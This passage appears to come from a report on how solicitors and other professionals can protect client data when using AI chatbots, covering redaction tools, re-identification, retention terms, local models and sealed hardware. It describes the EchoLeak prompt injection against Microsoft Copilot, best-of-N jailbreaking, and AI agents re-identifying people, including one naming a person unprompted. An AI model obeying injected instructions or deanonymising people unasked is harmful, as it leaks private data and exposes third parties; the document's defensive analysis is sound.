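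The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation in the same way. UK courts may take the ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

On this reasoning, the coded letter is still personal data for the solicitor's firm, because the firm has the original. The firm should therefore have told the family who might receive their data. The letter might not be personal data for OpenAI, which would strengthen the firm's position considerably. However, the ruling was about the duty to inform and didn't settle whether the firm would still need a processor contract.

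American health privacy law stops protecting a hospital's notes if the hospital de-identifies them in one of two ways. Under the "Safe Harbor" method, the hospital removes 18 categories of identifier, including names, most dates, record numbers and, as a catch-all, any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. It must also not know that what remains could identify someone. Alternatively, the hospital can get an expert to certify that the risk of identification is very small.

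None of these definitions limits professional confidentiality. A solicitor who removes the company names from a memo about a secret takeover may still have disclosed the takeover.

### How software finds identifying details

The simplest redaction tools use pattern rules, which match phone numbers and email addresses by their format. Many also use lists of common names and places. These tools are fast and predictable, but their rules can't distinguish "May" the month from "May" the name.

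Name recognisers are trained on documents in which people have marked the identifiers, and they use context to classify the words in a new document. They work best on documents like the ones they were trained on. A language model can instead follow a written instruction to list everything that might identify someone, and ordinary software then deletes the listed words.

*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) compared several tools on hospital text in which realistic substitutes had replaced the real identifiers. The table gives the share of identifiers that each tool missed entirely.

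| Tool | Nursing notes (889 identifiers) | Discharge summaries (29,023) | Invented clinical queries (2,976) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and word lists (deid) | 2.7% | 7.9% | 14.1% |
| Trained recogniser (Stanford/Penn) | 3.9% | 26.2% | 0.3% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 67.2% | 71.2% | 29.8% |
| Local language model, recogniser and rules together | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.3% |

Burkin's own tool, in the last row, and deid, which was built using the same collection of nursing notes, each had some advantage. Privacy Filter did surprisingly badly for a tool that scored 98% on a standard benchmark, though it ran with its default settings on unfamiliar text, and OpenAI's internal version may do better. Even so, a professional shouldn't assume a good benchmark score will carry over to case notes.

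Nearly half of the passages that Burkin's combined tool removed from the nursing notes weren't identifiers, though these made up less than 1% of the remaining text. Asking the language model to check its own work backfired, because it rejected about a quarter of the genuine identifiers it had found.

Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, tested tools for finding identifiers on 100 real notes from a children's cancer service in Texas. The notes contained 5,322 marked identifiers. Pattern rules alone found 57% of them. Two purpose-built systems found 76% and 80%, although one ran without the list of each patient's details that it normally also uses. The best all-round language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 96% but missed 211 identifiers, or about two per note.

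Many of those 211 were local shorthand, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital or the name of a building. When the researchers told the model to look for such terms, its misses of this kind fell from 61 to 13. The human annotators had missed some too. An expert reviewed 49 terms that the models had removed but the annotators had not marked, and all were genuine identifiers. A solicitor who redacts by hand could just as easily miss a school's nickname or a court reference.

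Results on legal text and email are similar. Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026), in *Redakto*, trained recognisers that found about 94% of the personal details in German emails and up to 96% of the marked names and legal terms in German court documents. The human rights judgments they used for a separate test averaged 86 names, dates and similar details each, so a tool that missed 5% would leave in about four per judgment.

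A tool's reported success rate can also depend on which details it was meant to remove. One widely cited study reported that a local language model removed 99.2% of the identifying characters from 250 German clinical letters. *Morpheus* (2026) points out that this figure covered only the patient's name, date of birth, identifier and address. Treatment dates and the hospital's name could have remained in the letters.

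### Tools that put the names back

Some tools replace identifying details on the user's computer before sending the text, and restore them in the answer. The chatbot would receive the solicitor's letter with "Child A" in place of the child's name, and the solicitor would see the real name in the answer. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes a private table, kept on the user's device, that matches each placeholder to the original. The tool can then restore the names by simple text replacement, as in *PAAC* (2026). Other tools use realistic substitutes instead of placeholders, so the chatbot receives natural sentences. *Semantically-Aware LLM Agent to Enhance Privacy in Conversational AI Services* (2025) describes one that chooses substitutes to fit the context.

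Names are easy to swap because the answer rarely depends on them, but facts are harder to swap. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) took 384 prompts, each with five sensitive statements, removed one statement at a time and used another model to score the answers. When the user wanted a specific task done, removing health details improved the answers very slightly, while removing details about relationships made them much worse. Replacing health details with invented ones was far worse than deleting them, because the chatbot treated the invented details as true. The solicitor would do better to write "a medical condition" than to swap the child's diagnosis for a different one.

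Liu and colleagues then built a small model that selects which details to keep, remove or replace. In its stricter mode, about 40% of the sensitive statements still reached the provider. Another model rated the answers from its more permissive mode at least as good as those to the original prompts 87% of the time. These tools therefore reduce the sensitive information the provider receives but don't come close to eliminating it.

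### How the remaining details identify people

Even if the solicitor removes every name, address and date, the letter still describes a firefighter with three children, one of whom has epilepsy.

The town has 50,000 residents. One in 500 is a firefighter, one in 25 has exactly three children, and one in 200 has a child with epilepsy. Multiplying the population by each share gives the number of residents expected to match:

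- firefighters: 50,000 × 1/500 = 100
- firefighters with three children: 100 × 1/25 = 4
- firefighters with three children, one with epilepsy: 4 × 1/200 = 0.02

The letter describes a real person, so at least one resident matches. The 0.02 means the chance that anyone else matches is only about 2%.

Multiplying the shares like this assumes that the details are independent, meaning that having one makes a person no more or less likely to have the others. These details are related. Firefighters are working-age adults, who are more likely than the average resident to have three children, and people with three children are more likely than average to have a child with any particular condition. If one in 12 firefighters has three children and one child in 100 has epilepsy, the expected number rises to about 100 × 1/12 × 3/100 = 0.25. The chance that somebody else matches is then about one in five,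 which is much higher than the simple calculation suggests but still too low to hide the family well.

This example also assumes that the reader knows the town. The provider probably does, because the letter comes from an account with the solicitor's name or email address, and the firm's website shows where it is based. PromptGraph's security analysis leaves out attacks that use records about the user, but a provider holding two years of the solicitor's chats has such records.

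A stranger who doesn't know about the epilepsy could only narrow the search to a handful of firefighters. A colleague at the fire station or a parent at the school may identify the person without searching, and would then learn about the custody dispute. The other parent would recognise the letter from almost any paragraph.

Researchers have known for decades that people can be identified from records that don't name them. Latanya Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Palacios and colleagues cite a study of hospital records from Washington State that contained no names or addresses. The researchers matched 35 of 81 patients named in news reports to their records.

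### AI agents that identify people

Matching of this kind used to take an expert or many hours of searching. AI agents with web access can now do much of it. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles. With names, links and other direct identifiers removed, the agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

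Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were easier to find than most, since they had never tried to hide. The agent did worse on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, it appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly, though the researchers could check these matches only by comparing each interview with public information.

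Users were easier to match when there was more text. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' film comments into two profiles and tried to match them. With the system set so that 90% of its matches were right, it matched 3% of users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more. By the same logic, a solicitor who discusses one case in a long chat reveals more with every message, even without typing a name.

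Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated two famous re-identification cases from the 2000s. In one, they gave agents two slightly altered film ratings and asked which of 1,000 anonymous Netflix users had made them. GPT-5 was right 79% of the time and Claude 4.5 was right 53% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the older method designed for the task. In the other, an agent read 40 search histories that AOL had released in 2006 and made ten identifications that the researchers could confirm. The researchers had picked those 40 because they kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. Ordinary histories would be harder to identify, but case files also keep returning to the same places and people.

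Agents sometimes identify people without being asked. In an artificial test by Ko and colleagues, Claude 4.5 named the right person in 16 of 20 cases during a task unrelated to identification. The test supplied both the anonymous and the named records, which made the match much easier than it would be with a solicitor's letter alone.

Li, Wen and Li (2026) test redaction most directly, in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*. They selected the 53 of 1,250 interview transcripts for which an earlier attack had produced verifiable evidence of who was speaking. They then anonymised these in various ways and had three AI agents try to identify the speakers again.

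After redaction with Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool, the agents still identified between 26 and 40 of the 53 speakers. Using a short prompt to ask a language model to anonymise the text left 11 to 18 identifiable. A more detailed prompt, which also told the model what to preserve, left 23 to 33. The researchers' own method searches for details that could identify each speaker and rewrites them. Its best versions left between none and seven speakers identifiable, but lost about a quarter to a third of the information a researcher might want, compared with about 4% for Presidio.

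These rates apply to people already known to be identifiable, whose transcripts made up only about 4% of the original set. Many also had jobs that leave traces online. A family in a custody dispute may leave very few, so an agent searching the web might find nothing. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) reports that language models posed little risk to well-anonymised Swiss court rulings. But courts anonymise judgments much more carefully than a solicitor is likely to anonymise a prompt.

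### When removing names is enough

Removing names from the solicitor's chat prevents much of the likely harm, because most people who might see it aren't determined adversaries. A contractor grading answers has no reason to look for the family. A thief with thousands of stolen chat histories will probably search them for passwords and bank details. If a shared chat turns up on Google with the child's name removed, nobody will find it by searching for that name. Removing names may also persuade a regulator that an upload was less serious. It can't withstand a determined adversary, which is why *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) criticises tools that remove words from prompts for creating "a misplaced sense of safety".

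Removing personal details also often has little effect on the quality of the answer. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) tested many versions of each prompt to find the least personal information that would still produce an equally good answer. For everyday prompts to GPT-5, 86% of the personal details could be removed entirely and another 9% could be made vaguer. When the researchers asked models to predict which details were necessary, the models tended to keep too much, and a busy professional may well do the same. Saha and colleagues similarly found that hiding names and dates made little difference when software predicted whether a court had found a human rights violation.

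Many professional tasks need no case facts. A solicitor can ask for a plain-English explanation of a court procedure, an accountant can test a spreadsheet formula on made-up figures, and a social worker can ask for a template for a home-visit report. Writing such a prompt from scratch is safer than cutting down a real document, because no client details can be left in by mistake. Removing names is enough when the facts are routine and fit thousands of people, such as a tenant being two months behind with the rent.

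Removing names isn't enough for case notes, medical histories, chronologies or safeguarding reports, because the details that make them useful also single a person out. It also isn't enough when the case has been in the news, the client lives in a small community, or an opponent might obtain the text. The family's letter would still be a risk without names, but the solicitor doesn't need to paste in all of it. The paragraphs explaining how a court decides where a child should live probably take up much of the two pages and would read the same for any family. The chatbot could shorten those, and the solicitor could shorten the paragraphs about the child by hand.

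## What business accounts, local models and sealed hardware change

When a task needs the whole document, names included, the solicitor's firm can buy a service whose provider promises to protect the text, or use technology that stops the provider reading it. A promise is easier to get and may be enough for most client letters, but the promises vary by plan, by feature and, since June 2026, by model.

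### What a business account adds

The best-known promise is that the provider won't train on the firm's data. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on text sent through its API unless the customer opted in. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. Both companies let the customer agree to training, so the firm should check that no administrator has done so.

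A business account also normally comes with the processor contract that a personal account lacks. *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by three lawyers at Milbank, calls for a signed data processing agreement for any AI tool used in legal work, with a ban on training, an explicit duty of confidence and zero data retention. It also says the provider should tell the firm when somebody demands the firm's data. The solicitor could then claim privilege over the family's letter before the provider handed it over.

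The Milbank lawyers think using an enterprise service on such terms would not count as disclosure to a third party under *Heppner*. But they warn that a firm may have to prove at short notice which terms applied. The prosecutors in *Heppner* quoted Anthropic's consumer policy without producing evidence that it governed the defendant's account. Proving which terms applied would be harder for a firm whose solicitors use both personal and business accounts.

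An administrator can usually decide how long the account keeps conversations. In June 2025, OpenAI gave this control to administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise and of Edu, its version for universities. Once a chat was deleted, OpenAI still had its usual 30 days to erase it. The Milbank lawyers suggest that companies could discard chats after 21 days unless they need them for a court case. Under such a rule, if the solicitor pasted in the letter on 1 June, it would leave the chat history on 22 June, and OpenAI would erase its copy by 22 July.

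Administrators may also get logs of what staff type. In October 2026 OpenAI introduced locked chats, which a user can open only with a four-digit PIN or the device's security check. Locking a chat hides it from a colleague who picks up the solicitor's phone. In an Enterprise account, however, the firm can still retrieve the chat from message logs, and the firm's retention rules still apply. On a personal account, the PIN doesn't change how OpenAI stores the chat or whether OpenAI uses it for training, according to *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (Tronco, 2026).

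These logs let a firm investigate a mistake, but they also let more people read the letter. A law firm that keeps one team away from another team's case has to apply the same separation to the staff who can open the logs.

Choosing a storage region doesn't always keep data in that region. A London firm that uses OpenAI's API can ask for storage in the UK, but OpenAI offers processing within the chosen region only for the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. It may therefore process the letter elsewhere and store it there temporarily. A Dublin firm that chooses the European region can have both storage and processing there. Any region outside the United States requires OpenAI's approval and an amendment on retention, and newer models cost 10% more when the customer chooses a region. The choice doesn't cover account details or usage statistics.

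Some providers also let a firm hold the encryption keys for its stored data. If the firm withdraws its key, the stored letter becomes unreadable. The keys give much less protection while the provider is processing the letter, because the model needs unencrypted text and the provider's systems must decrypt the letter each time.

### Small-team plans

A plan sold to small firms may give them less control than an enterprise plan. The order to preserve deleted chats covered ChatGPT Team but not Enterprise. For ordinary deletion, OpenAI said in June 2025 that each Team user decided whether to keep a conversation, while in Enterprise the administrator decided. A partner in a five-solicitor firm on the Team plan could tell colleagues to delete client letters but had no central setting to enforce this.

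The Milbank lawyers say consumer privacy policies can govern some products marketed for business or professional use, such as Google's Gemini Enterprise Starter edition, Claude Team and ChatGPT Pro. They advise lawyers to presume that any "team", "pro" or "starter" product is inadequate.

That warning applies to ChatGPT Pro, which is a personal subscription despite its name. The case against Claude Team looks weaker, because Anthropic classes Claude for Work, which includes Team, as commercial. A small firm should check which agreement a plan uses and who controls deletion, rather than reject it for having "Team" in its name.

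### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Under zero data retention, the provider stores neither the prompt nor the answer, so the preservation order did not affect customers with that agreement. Zero retention protects the letter against more of the risks than any other contractual promise.

Zero retention is also the hardest promise for a small practice to get. OpenAI and Anthropic both require customers to apply for it, and offer it mainly to organisations that connect their own software through the API. Anthropic does not extend it to Claude for Work unless the two sides agree otherwise. A firm could have a zero-retention agreement for its drafting software while its solicitors had no such protection when typing into the provider's ordinary chat window. A practical reason for this is that a service can't show users last week's conversations without storing them.

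A firm that buys drafting software also has to check what the software company stores, because that company may keep every letter even if the model's provider keeps nothing.

Several features store text even with zero retention switched on. If a developer uploads the family's letter through Anthropic's file service, the file stays there until somebody deletes it. Putting the text directly into the request avoids this. OpenAI makes a similar exception for uploaded files and for its service for storing conversations. When a program requests an answer in the background and collects it later, OpenAI stores the answer on disk for about ten minutes. It may also keep encrypted numbers computed from a prompt for up to 24 hours to avoid repeating the calculation. Zero retention also doesn't bind the companies that provide web searches and connected services.

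Anthropic keeps the results of its safety checks but not the text, with exceptions for legal duties and combating misuse. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse and keeps any that its software flags so that a person can review them, because American law requires it to report such material. The software might wrongly flag a clinical photograph uploaded by a paediatrician or child protection worker, and somebody at OpenAI would then see it.

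### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering unconditional zero retention for its most capable models. That day it released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners. Anthropic would keep every prompt and answer for 30 days on every platform that offered either model, including those run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, as it stood in July, made no exception for customers who already had zero retention.

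The rule affected organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing, which are likely to include many with the strictest duties of confidence. It made no difference to people with Free, Pro or Max accounts, because Anthropic already kept their chats, or to staff using the ordinary chat window in a business account.

Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests. One is "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 1 in 200 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − (199/200)⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests can't detect this pattern, because each request looks only slightly odd on its own.

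*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) says Anthropic reported in September that an operation against roughly 50 organisations had used an AI agent that delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Anthropic also says some attackers use credentials stolen from its business customers. An attack could therefore come from a law firm's account even if no one at the firm misused it.

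By default, no Anthropic staff can read the conversations it keeps. If its automated systems flag a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and the system records each time they do in a log they can't alter. The system deletes conversations after 30 days unless it has flagged them or the law requires Anthropic to keep them. Eligible organisations can add their own encryption keys and get records of access.

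These terms are much better than a consumer account's, but a regulated firm could still find them unacceptable. Customers told Anthropic that if a new company held their data, they would have to notify all their own customers and change contracts. Some organisations also have rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and those rules don't allow access by Anthropic's reviewers. A solicitor defending an alleged hacker has every reason to discuss the attack in detail, and those conversations seem more likely than most to trigger a review. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes Anthropic's risk report, in which the company conceded that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

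A firm could avoid the rule by using an older Claude model that its zero-retention agreement still covered. The family's solicitor would lose very little by doing this, since shortening a letter doesn't require the most capable model. A firm analysing thousands of documents for a fraud trial might lose more.

It was also unclear where the text went. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock service had been able to use Claude without their prompts leaving Amazon's systems. When Amazon announced Fable 5, it warned that the data of customers who accepted retention would leave its "data and security boundary" (InfoQ, 2026). By July, Anthropic was telling Bedrock customers that the retained data stayed with Amazon. The arrangement may have changed in between. A hospital that had approved Bedrock because of the old boundary would have needed to ask Amazon which statement applied to its account.

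### How Anthropic changed course

On 1 September, after consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system for monitoring conversations without holding them itself. The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of them for patterns of serious misuse. If it finds one, it alerts the customer's security staff, who investigate. According to Pogorelec, the alert contains no prompts or answers, and nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations.

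The system entered public beta in late November 2026 on Anthropic's platform and on Amazon's and Google's, with Microsoft's to follow. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but the firm pays its cloud company for storage. The storage, the keys and the fully automated review are separate options, so a firm that turns on only one doesn't get the protection of the others.

For now, eligible organisations can use Fable with zero retention if Anthropic or their cloud provider has notified them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this to an organisation's own internal applications, though some products built on Claude may offer it to their customers on terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic can change or withdraw this temporary arrangement. For everyone else, *Data retention practices for Covered Models* still sets a 30-day retention period, which Anthropic has applied to each new version, most recently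 Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

The new system meets the main objection from regulated firms, since no outsider has to read privileged material. But "zero retention" now means something narrower than it did before June, because a copy of the family's letter would exist for a while in the firm's own cloud account. An opponent could ask a court to order the firm to produce it, and a misconfigured setting could expose it to the internet, as has happened with other companies' cloud storage. A firm that promised clients nobody would store their prompts would have to change that promise.

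### Whether OpenAI has a similar rule

OpenAI took advantage of Anthropic's difficulty on 19 August, when it promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models and previewed a monitoring system called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day retention. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced a system with a similar design.

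OpenAI's version also examines related conversations in storage the customer controls. When it detects a risk, it sends OpenAI the category and severity, which OpenAI can use to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer gets the full alert and may send OpenAI the conversation to appeal. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes the promise as one made to enterprise customers, so it does not cover a solicitor with a free account.

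OpenAI's API terms let it keep customer text in more cases than the announcement suggests. OpenAI may withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models if it gives written notice in advance. It may then keep the customer's text in encrypted logs on its own systems, where people can't review it unless the law requires them to. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may instead keep the conversations its software flags and have people read them.

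The two companies have reserved similar powers but use them differently. Anthropic applied retention to everyone using certain models and then made exceptions, while OpenAI starts from zero retention and can remove it customer by customer. Under either company's terms, a firm can't treat zero retention as permanent, so it needs somebody to read the notices and an older model or another provider to fall back on.

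### Two faults in Microsoft's business assistant

Faulty software may expose a firm's data even when the firm has negotiated good terms. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a useful test case because Microsoft sells it to organisations on the kind of terms the barrister Peter Fields recommends, and it can search an employee's email and files.

In June 2025, researchers at the security company Aim disclosed EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that didn't require the victim to click on anything. An attacker could email hidden instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email as background, follow the instructions and leak private information from other messages or files through a web address that the employee's software loaded automatically. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the researchers published it and said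 it knew of no affected customers.

In the other fault, which involved no attacker, Copilot Chat had been summarising emails labelled confidential in users' drafts and sent folders, even where the organisation had set a rule to keep such emails away from Copilot. Microsoft confirmed the fault early in 2026, blamed an error in its code, and began rolling out a fix in February. It said the fault had not shown anybody information they weren't already allowed to see.

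If that is right, the email fault was less serious than some headlines about "confidential emails" implied, because Copilot was summarising users' own messages for them. But the firm had decided that software should not process those messages, and for several weeks Copilot processed them anyway. A solicitor might have labelled the letter to the family to prevent this. EchoLeak was potentially much worse because it could have sent the letter to a stranger, though nobody is known to have used it against a real firm.

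Both faults could occur even if Microsoft kept its promises about training and human review, so checking every clause of the contract would not have made a firm safer. The contract would still have helped afterwards, because it obliges the provider to report breaches and supports the argument that the firm took reasonable care. Fields is probably right that the client would not lose privilege through a theft of this kind, but that would be little comfort to the family if the other parent had already read the letter.

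The faults are also a reason to doubt that an enterprise product is safer than a free one in every respect, because an assistant connected to the firm's mailboxes can reach far more information than one pasted letter contains. A business account with no connections to email or files avoids most of this danger, but staff have to do some copying and pasting.

### Models on the firm's own computers

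When an open-weight model runs on an office computer, no outside company can train on the letter, review it or give it to a court. After downloading the model and a program to run it, the firm can disconnect the computer from the internet. The developer's location makes no difference. The Dutch regulator's warning about DeepSeek concerned text that people send to the company's chatbot, but a DeepSeek model running offline sends the company nothing.

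The computer's memory limits which models a firm can run. The minimum in gigabytes is roughly the number of parameters in billions, multiplied by the bits used to store each one and divided by eight. A model with 30 billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, needs about 15 gigabytes plus some room for the text it is processing, which fits on a well-equipped laptop. At the same compression, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes. That requires a server with several specialised processors, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

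The best open-weight models are only some months behind the best proprietary ones, but they tend to be large. For a small firm, the relevant comparison is between the chatbot its solicitors would otherwise use and a model that runs on computers it can afford. A small model can usually shorten a letter or correct its grammar. It is more likely to miss a qualification in a long chronology or the one relevant paragraph in a lengthy report. Such errors can harm a client as much as a leak, as in the Australian insurer's case. The firm can try the model on invented letters first and compare the results with what a colleague would write.

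Running a model locally also makes the firm responsible for security that a provider would otherwise handle:

- The chat program may save conversations on the computer's disk, and backups may copy them. A stolen laptop then exposes them unless the firm has encrypted the disk.
- If several people share one machine, the firm has to control who can connect to it. A wrong setting could leave the model, and perhaps its chat history, reachable from the internet.
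- Some formats for model files can run hidden code when a program opens them. The firm should use a format that stores only the parameters, from a publisher it can identify.
- Some programs offer local and remote models in the same menu. A solicitor who picks the wrong one sends the letter to a server after all.
- Someone has to install updates, including on a machine that is normally offline.

A firm creates another risk if it fine-tunes the model on its old case files. In the Munich experiments, models fine-tuned on hospital records retained some of the patients' names. In a law firm, a model trained on all clients' files could reveal one client's affairs to a solicitor acting for another.

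A firm can also rent a server from a cloud company and run an open-weight model there. The firm chooses the model and what data to store, but the cloud company controls the hardware, so the firm still needs a contract with that company. For a sole practitioner who mostly redrafts letters, running a modest model on an ordinary laptop may well be the simplest safe option. A firm of 200 people would need staff to run the system, and might protect its clients better by buying a good enterprise service than by running its own system badly.

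### Hardware that seals data from its operator

Cloud companies can normally look inside the computers they rent out. Confidential computing aims to prevent this. The processor runs the program in a protected area and encrypts that area's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so the company's staff and software see only scrambled data.

The solicitor's device needs some way to know that it is talking to such a machine and not to an ordinary server. It can find out through remote attestation:

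1. When the server starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Changing even one character of the software would change the fingerprint.
2. The processor signs the fingerprint, along with a new encryption key for that session, using a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The solicitor's device checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificate. It then compares the fingerprint with a published list of software that outsiders have been able to inspect.
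4. If everything matches, the device encrypts the letter with the session key. Only the program inside the protected area can decrypt it.

Apple uses a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) describes it as at least a partial solution for running queries on a company's servers without giving the company broad access to the data.

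Attestation gives the firm more than a contract does, because the firm can check a claim it would otherwise have to take on trust. But it proves only which program the server is running, so a program that copies every prompt to a log can still pass the check. The protection depends on someone competent having read the published software, and on the firm's device refusing to connect to a server running anything else.

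The hardware has weaknesses too. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they intercepted traffic between the processor and its memory on current Intel and AMD systems and recovered secrets that let them forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server, and chip manufacturers generally don't promise protection against that. This limit is reasonable for many customers because intruders rarely get into data centres, but here the hardware is supposed to keep out the company that operates the data centre, which already has physical access.

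An operator might also try to steer one user's requests to a machine it has tampered with. To prevent this, Apple hides who sent each request by routing it through relays run by other companies, which works as long as those companies don't collude with Apple. When the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's comparable system for WhatsApp, it found a flaw that could have let a malicious server identify individual users by giving each a different key.

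*Improving Safety with Privacy* lists software updates, appeals and incident handling among the problems providers still have to solve before they can offer this routinely. Its author, Tetali, leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems. Each update changes the fingerprint, so someone has to inspect the new version before users' devices should accept it. Appeals are hard because a reviewer who can't read a conversation can't easily tell whether the software was right to flag it.

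Sealed hardware would have prevented most of the provider practices that worry the family, including contractors reading chats and long-term storage that nobody outside the company can inspect. It would not have prevented EchoLeak, in which the assistant sent the information out. For now, a firm is more likely to get this protection from a specialist supplier or cloud company than from the chatbots its staff already know.

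### OpenAI's plan for client-side encryption

With client-side encryption, the user's device scrambles a message before sending it and keeps the key. Messaging apps do this so that only the two people talking can read the conversation. But Axios points out that in a chatbot conversation, the provider's server is at one end and has to read the question to answer it.

OpenAI could still encrypt the saved history with a key that stays on the solicitor's phone. A thief who broke into OpenAI could not then read the stored letter, and OpenAI would have no readable copy to give a court. Hiding the letter while the model works on it is much harder and would probably require sealed hardware. Features such as long-term memory also depend on OpenAI having access to past chats.

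In August 2025 OpenAI was considering encryption for temporary chats only. That November it announced a plan to encrypt users' messages generally, with no release date, and a year later it doesn't appear to have released the feature. The PIN on the locked chats of October 2026 controls who can open a chat on the solicitor's device, but OpenAI can still read its own copy. A professional should therefore assume that OpenAI can read what goes into a personal account.

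The table compares the options for a firm that wants help with the family's letter. "Connected" means the assistant can read the firm's email or files.

| Option | Training on the letter | Copy stored by the provider | Provider's staff reading it | Court order to the provider | Hidden instructions in documents | What the firm still has to manage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer account, training off | Mostly removed | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains, worse if connected | Everything, without administrator controls |
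| Small-team business account | Removed by default | Remains | Reduced | Remains | Remains, worse if connected | Which terms apply, and whether users delete chats |
| Enterprise account | Removed by default | Reduced by deletion rules | Reduced | Reduced | Remains, worse if connected | Access to logs, and what the assistant can reach |
| API with zero data retention | Removed by default | Removed, except for some features | Mostly removed | Mostly removed | Remains, worse if connected | Copies kept by the software that uses the API |
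| Zero retention with monitoring in the firm's storage | Removed by default | Moved to the firm's cloud account | Mostly removed | Mostly removed, but a court can order the firm to produce its copy | Remains, worse if connected | Security of that storage, and the alerts |
| Open-weight model on the firm's computer | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed | Reduced if the computer is offline | Hardware, updates, backups and weaker answers |
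| Sealed hardware with attestation | Removed if the inspected software keeps nothing | Removed on the same condition | Mostly removed | Mostly removed | Remains, worse if connected | Checking the attestation, and trust in the chip's maker |
| Client-side encryption, as OpenAI plans it | Depends on the design | Remains, but unreadable | Removed for stored chats, apart from serious safety cases | Mostly removed for stored chats | Remains, worse if connected | Keys on users' devices, once the feature exists |

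## How organisations keep client data out of consumer chatbots

A firm that pays for even the best business AI account can still lose control of client data, because a solicitor may use a free chatbot instead. Staff use of AI tools that their organisation has not authorised is called unapproved use, or shadow AI. Organisations have tried to prevent it with policies, training, website blocks and approved alternatives. The most detailed accounts of how these measures fail come from two Australian public bodies and a Dutch city.

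### How common unapproved use is

In the Netherlands, 55% of municipal employees use AI tools at work without formal guidelines or support, according to NL Times' *Over half of municipal workers are using AI* (2025). About 90% of municipalities worry that this will lead to data breaches or poor security. The 55% covers any use of AI, from translating a public notice to summarising a child's file, so the share of employees who enter residents' data must be lower.

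In November 2026, the Dutch radio station BNR published surveys of councillors, aldermen, council clerks and municipal secretaries. A large majority used chatbots, mostly to write, analyse and summarise documents, but reportedly not for confidential documents or personal data (Dagblad010, *Werkdruk ambtenaren stijgt door groeiende AI-inzet raadsleden*, 2026). The surveys may understate such use, because an official who had pasted a resident's file into a chatbot would have good reason not to tell a journalist.

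Security companies track the data that staff send to AI tools by measuring network traffic. Zscaler, which sells software for inspecting and blocking network traffic, reported in June 2026 that its customers' staff had sent 93% more data to AI tools than a year earlier. *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) gives the total as 18,033 terabytes. Zscaler also counted over 410 million breaches of its customers' data rules involving ChatGPT, up 99%.

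The 93% figure covers company data in general, and the share that is client data is unknown. It also doesn't separate personal accounts from business ones, and it could rise simply because Zscaler gained customers. A rule breach means that software matched some text to a pattern, and that text could be a patient's record or a harmless string of digits. Zscaler's figures are decent evidence that staff send AI tools far more text than they used to, but they don't measure how many professionals paste client letters into free accounts.

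### The court report in Victoria

Around September 2023, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court. The report concerned a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences, though not against the child. The court had already removed the child from their care under interim orders and needed the report to decide what should happen next.

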